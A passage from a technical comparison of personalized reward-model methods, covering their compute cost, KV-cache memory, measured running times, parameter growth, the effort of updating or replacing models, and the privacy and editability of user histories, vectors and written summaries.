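All of this would fit on one ordinary drive, so storage is no reason to prefer one method over another. Input length matters much more. A summary makes the input about 1.3 times as long as the shared model's, while the raw history makes it 18 times as long.

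A SynthesizeMe prompt can be nearly as long as the raw history. It may include all seven comparisons from the guessing stage, which take 4,200 tokens, plus the judge's reasoning and the persona. Using the persona alone would make the prompt much shorter, but most of SynthesizeMe's benefit with the 70B judge came from the examples.

Vectors and weights add almost no time to scoring, because processing the reply takes nearly all of it. On one A6000 GPU, Ma and colleagues found that reward models with about 8 billion parameters took 37 milliseconds per reply on average. Their own ranking model, which has 2.8 million parameters, took 0.0015 milliseconds if the reply's embedding was already available and 2.1 milliseconds if it had to be computed. The large models ran on slower software, which explains part of the gap. Ma and colleagues did not time VPL, PAL, PReF or LoRe, but their versions of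 these methods used the same embeddings and were about as large as the ranking model, so they should be similarly fast.

A chatbot already computes such embeddings as it writes, so a company that runs its own chatbot could score replies with very little extra computation. A separate 8B reward model can take longer to score replies than the chatbot takes to write them. In this test, the chatbot wrote 64 short replies in 0.65 seconds, and a large reward model took 2.4 seconds to score them.

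An LLM judge compares replies in pairs, which is a further disadvantage when there are many candidates. To choose the best of 64 replies with SynthesizeMe, Ma and colleagues ran a knockout tournament of 63 comparisons, each requiring the user's persona and examples in the prompt.

### Saving the model's work on the history

A service can avoid reprocessing the raw history for every question. A language model computes numbers called keys and values for each token it reads, and uses them to process later tokens. The service can cache these numbers and load them for the next question. Scoring a reply then requires processing 350 new tokens instead of 6,350. The new tokens still have to attend to the saved ones, which adds roughly a fifth to the work per token, so the total work is close to that of a shared reward model.

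The saving in computation requires a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token:

32 × (8 + 8) × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token.

At 16-bit precision, the cached numbers take up 128 KiB per token, or about 0.8 GB for one user's 6,000 tokens. A million users would need almost 800 terabytes, about 33,000 times as much as the text itself. An 80 GB GPU that already holds the model's 16 GB of weights has room for about 80 users' histories. Keeping the numbers in GPU memory is therefore practical for people currently using the chatbot, but for everyone else the service has to load them from slower storage or recompute them.

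The cache also works only if the history stays the same and comes before the question. If a system picks different examples for each question, it has to process the examples each time. Averaging over several orders of the examples requires a separate cache for each order.

Including raw history adds proportionally fewer tokens when a service scores many replies to one question, because the model can read the history and the prompt once for all of them. With 16 replies, it processes 6,100 + 16 × 250 = 10,100 tokens. A shared model that also reads the prompt once, but without the history, processes 4,100. The history therefore multiplies the number of tokens by about 2.5, compared with 18 when scoring a single reply.

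### Measured running times

*P-GenRM* reports how long several methods took on the full Chatbot Arena test set of PersonalRewardBench. All except o3 ran on eight A100 GPUs.

| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with P-GenRM's instructions, untrained | 14 |
| P-GenRM 8B, one profile | 14 |
| P-GenRM 8B, averaging 12 profiles | 18 |
| P-GenRM 8B, averaging 24 profiles | 23 |
| SynthesizeMe with a trained 8B reward model | 24 |
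| Llama 3.1 70B with P-GenRM's instructions, untrained | 39 |
| SynthesizeMe with a trained 70B reward model | 90 |
| o3 with P-GenRM's instructions | 86 |

The time for o3 is not comparable with the others. The researchers used o3 through an API, with at most 40 requests at once, so its time depends on the provider's hardware and how busy the provider was.

SynthesizeMe's 24 minutes are surprising because its trained reward model outputs only a number, whereas P-GenRM writes an assessment. The time probably includes building the personas, although *P-GenRM* doesn't specify this. If so, the table includes time that SynthesizeMe spends only once per user, while P-GenRM has to write new assessments for every comparison. SynthesizeMe with the 8B model would then be faster after enough questions from the same users.

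Averaging 24 profiles took only 62% longer than using one. The paper attributes this to the model reading the user's prompt once and then writing several assessments in parallel. This works well when the GPUs have spare capacity, as they may have had in this test. In a busy service, other people's requests would use that capacity, and the cost would depend more on the total amount of work.

With the example's lengths, a P-GenRM prompt contains three past comparisons and the new one, which total 2,400 tokens before instructions. Each of the eight borrowed profiles needs its own prompt because it uses another person's choices. To compare two replies, P-GenRM therefore reads nine prompts, or 21,600 tokens, and writes 24 assessments. A shared reward model reads 700 tokens and writes no assessments. The P-GenRM paper acknowledges that writing assessments may be slower than outputting a score directly.

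### Counting parameters as users are added

Cai and colleagues compared how the number of trainable parameters grows with the number of users. It grows proportionally for PAL and LoRe, which fit separate weights for each person, and stays constant for GPO and VPL. MRM also adds weights for every user, but it had the fewest parameters in total at every size they tested.

This comparison understates what GPO and VPL need as the number of users grows. VPL's encoder computes the user vector, so the vector doesn't count as a trainable parameter, but the service still has to store it or recompute it for each question. For a million users, 512-number vectors contain 512 million numbers, while 16 low-rank weights per user come to 16 million. GPO has to keep an even larger set of embeddings. The storage figures above better reflect what a service would need, and by that measure low-rank weights are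 the smallest representation.

### Adding a choice or replacing the model

When the user makes an eleventh choice, a system that uses raw history adds 600 tokens to the end of that history, and any cache it has remains valid. VPL and the low-rank models embed the two new replies, then rerun the encoder or adjust the weights. VRF, which multiplies together one bell curve per comparison, can update its curve without reprocessing the older choices.

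Summaries take more work to update. PLUS would read all 6,600 tokens again to write a new one. AlignXplore+ instead revises the old summary, which requires about 700 tokens, but a mistake in the old summary can remain in the new one. Rerunning SynthesizeMe would take up to 221 calls, so a service would probably wait for several new choices first.

Replacing the reward model affects vectors the most. VPL vectors work only with the model that was trained with them, so developers have to train a new encoder and recompute every user's vector. Low-rank weights have the same problem when the shared functions change, and a cache works only with the model that produced it.

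Recomputing the vectors is fairly fast. Ma and colleagues needed between 7 and 118 milliseconds to embed one user's profile, depending on the dataset. At that rate, a million users would take between two and 33 hours on a single GPU. Retraining the shared parts and storing every user's original choices for recomputation demand more resources.

A written summary can be reused with a new model unchanged, and both PLUS's summaries and SynthesizeMe's prompts have helped judges that did not write them. This advantage is greatest with an LLM judge, which needs no training. A reward model that reads summaries must be retrained to use them when developers replace its underlying language model.

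### What users can read, correct and delete

The raw history contains everything the user typed in those conversations. In the running example, it would reveal that the person has asked about a home office and about running and knee pain. A summary such as "Prefers short replies and likes sources, but will give up a source for brevity" would not reveal those topics.

Written summaries can reveal what a user discussed. PLUS includes an instruction to ignore topics, but one of the summaries that Nam and colleagues published mentions comparisons of charities and architectural advice. P-GenRM's borrowed profiles create a different risk, because the prompt used to score one user's replies contains another user's conversations. If the service logs the written assessment or shows it to the user, the assessment could disclose something about the other person.

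A user vector can reveal someone's private preferences even though people can't read it. Anyone who has the vector and the reward model can score two opposing answers to a political or religious question and see which one the model predicts the person would prefer. Two low-rank weights can reveal much less than 512 numbers because they only describe how much each of two shared functions counts for that person.

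Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive information before training. Cai and colleagues add that a model may memorize private details even without user names, and suggest storing less about each person and keeping it for a shorter time. That advice is hard to follow with user vectors, because once a service has deleted the original choices, it can't compute new vectors for its next model, and every user has to start again. A service that uses summaries can delete the conversations and still change models.

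A written summary is also easier to correct. A user who sees the summary above and disagrees with the last part can change it in a few seconds. With a vector or low-rank weights, the same user would have to make more choices and hope they shift the predictions. Someone whose raw history is in the prompt could delete an accidental choice, but couldn't explain the others. P-GenRM writes a new profile for every question, so a correction would disappear unless the service saved it separately.

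Nam and colleagues propose letting people read and edit their summaries, but they did not test whether edits improve predictions. Edits might not help, since PRISM participants' own ratings of what they cared about predicted the choices of users seen in training no better than PLUS's summaries did.
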